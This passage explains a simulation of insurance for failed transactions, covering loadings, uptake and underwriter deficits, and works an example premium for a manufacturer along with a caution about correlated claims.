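Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew every failure rate exactly and added no loading, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended with a deficit. With a loading of 100%, users' losses fell by only 24%, because the higher premium reduced the share of users who bought cover from 44.6% to 12.6%.

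Errors in the estimated failure rate did much more damage. When the underwriter missed every real risk, its premiums looked cheap, 82% of users bought cover, and its deficit grew almost fiftyfold. High uptake can therefore be a sign that an insurer is about to fail. Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is the bottleneck. They say the simulation tests the mechanism and does not try to match real failure rates.

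The manufacturer's premium would depend heavily on the estimated chance of a breach. An insurer that accepted the 2% estimate and added a loading of 30% (an invented figure) would charge about $7,700 a year for full cover without a cap. If the true chance were 20%, the insurer would expect to pay out $59,000 a year, nearly eight times the premium.

The simulation also draws each failure independently, so it leaves out common shocks, which could bring an underwriter hundreds of claims in one week. Before relying on such cover, a deployer should ask how much money the underwriter has set aside for such a week and whether the contract caps the underwriter's total payout.
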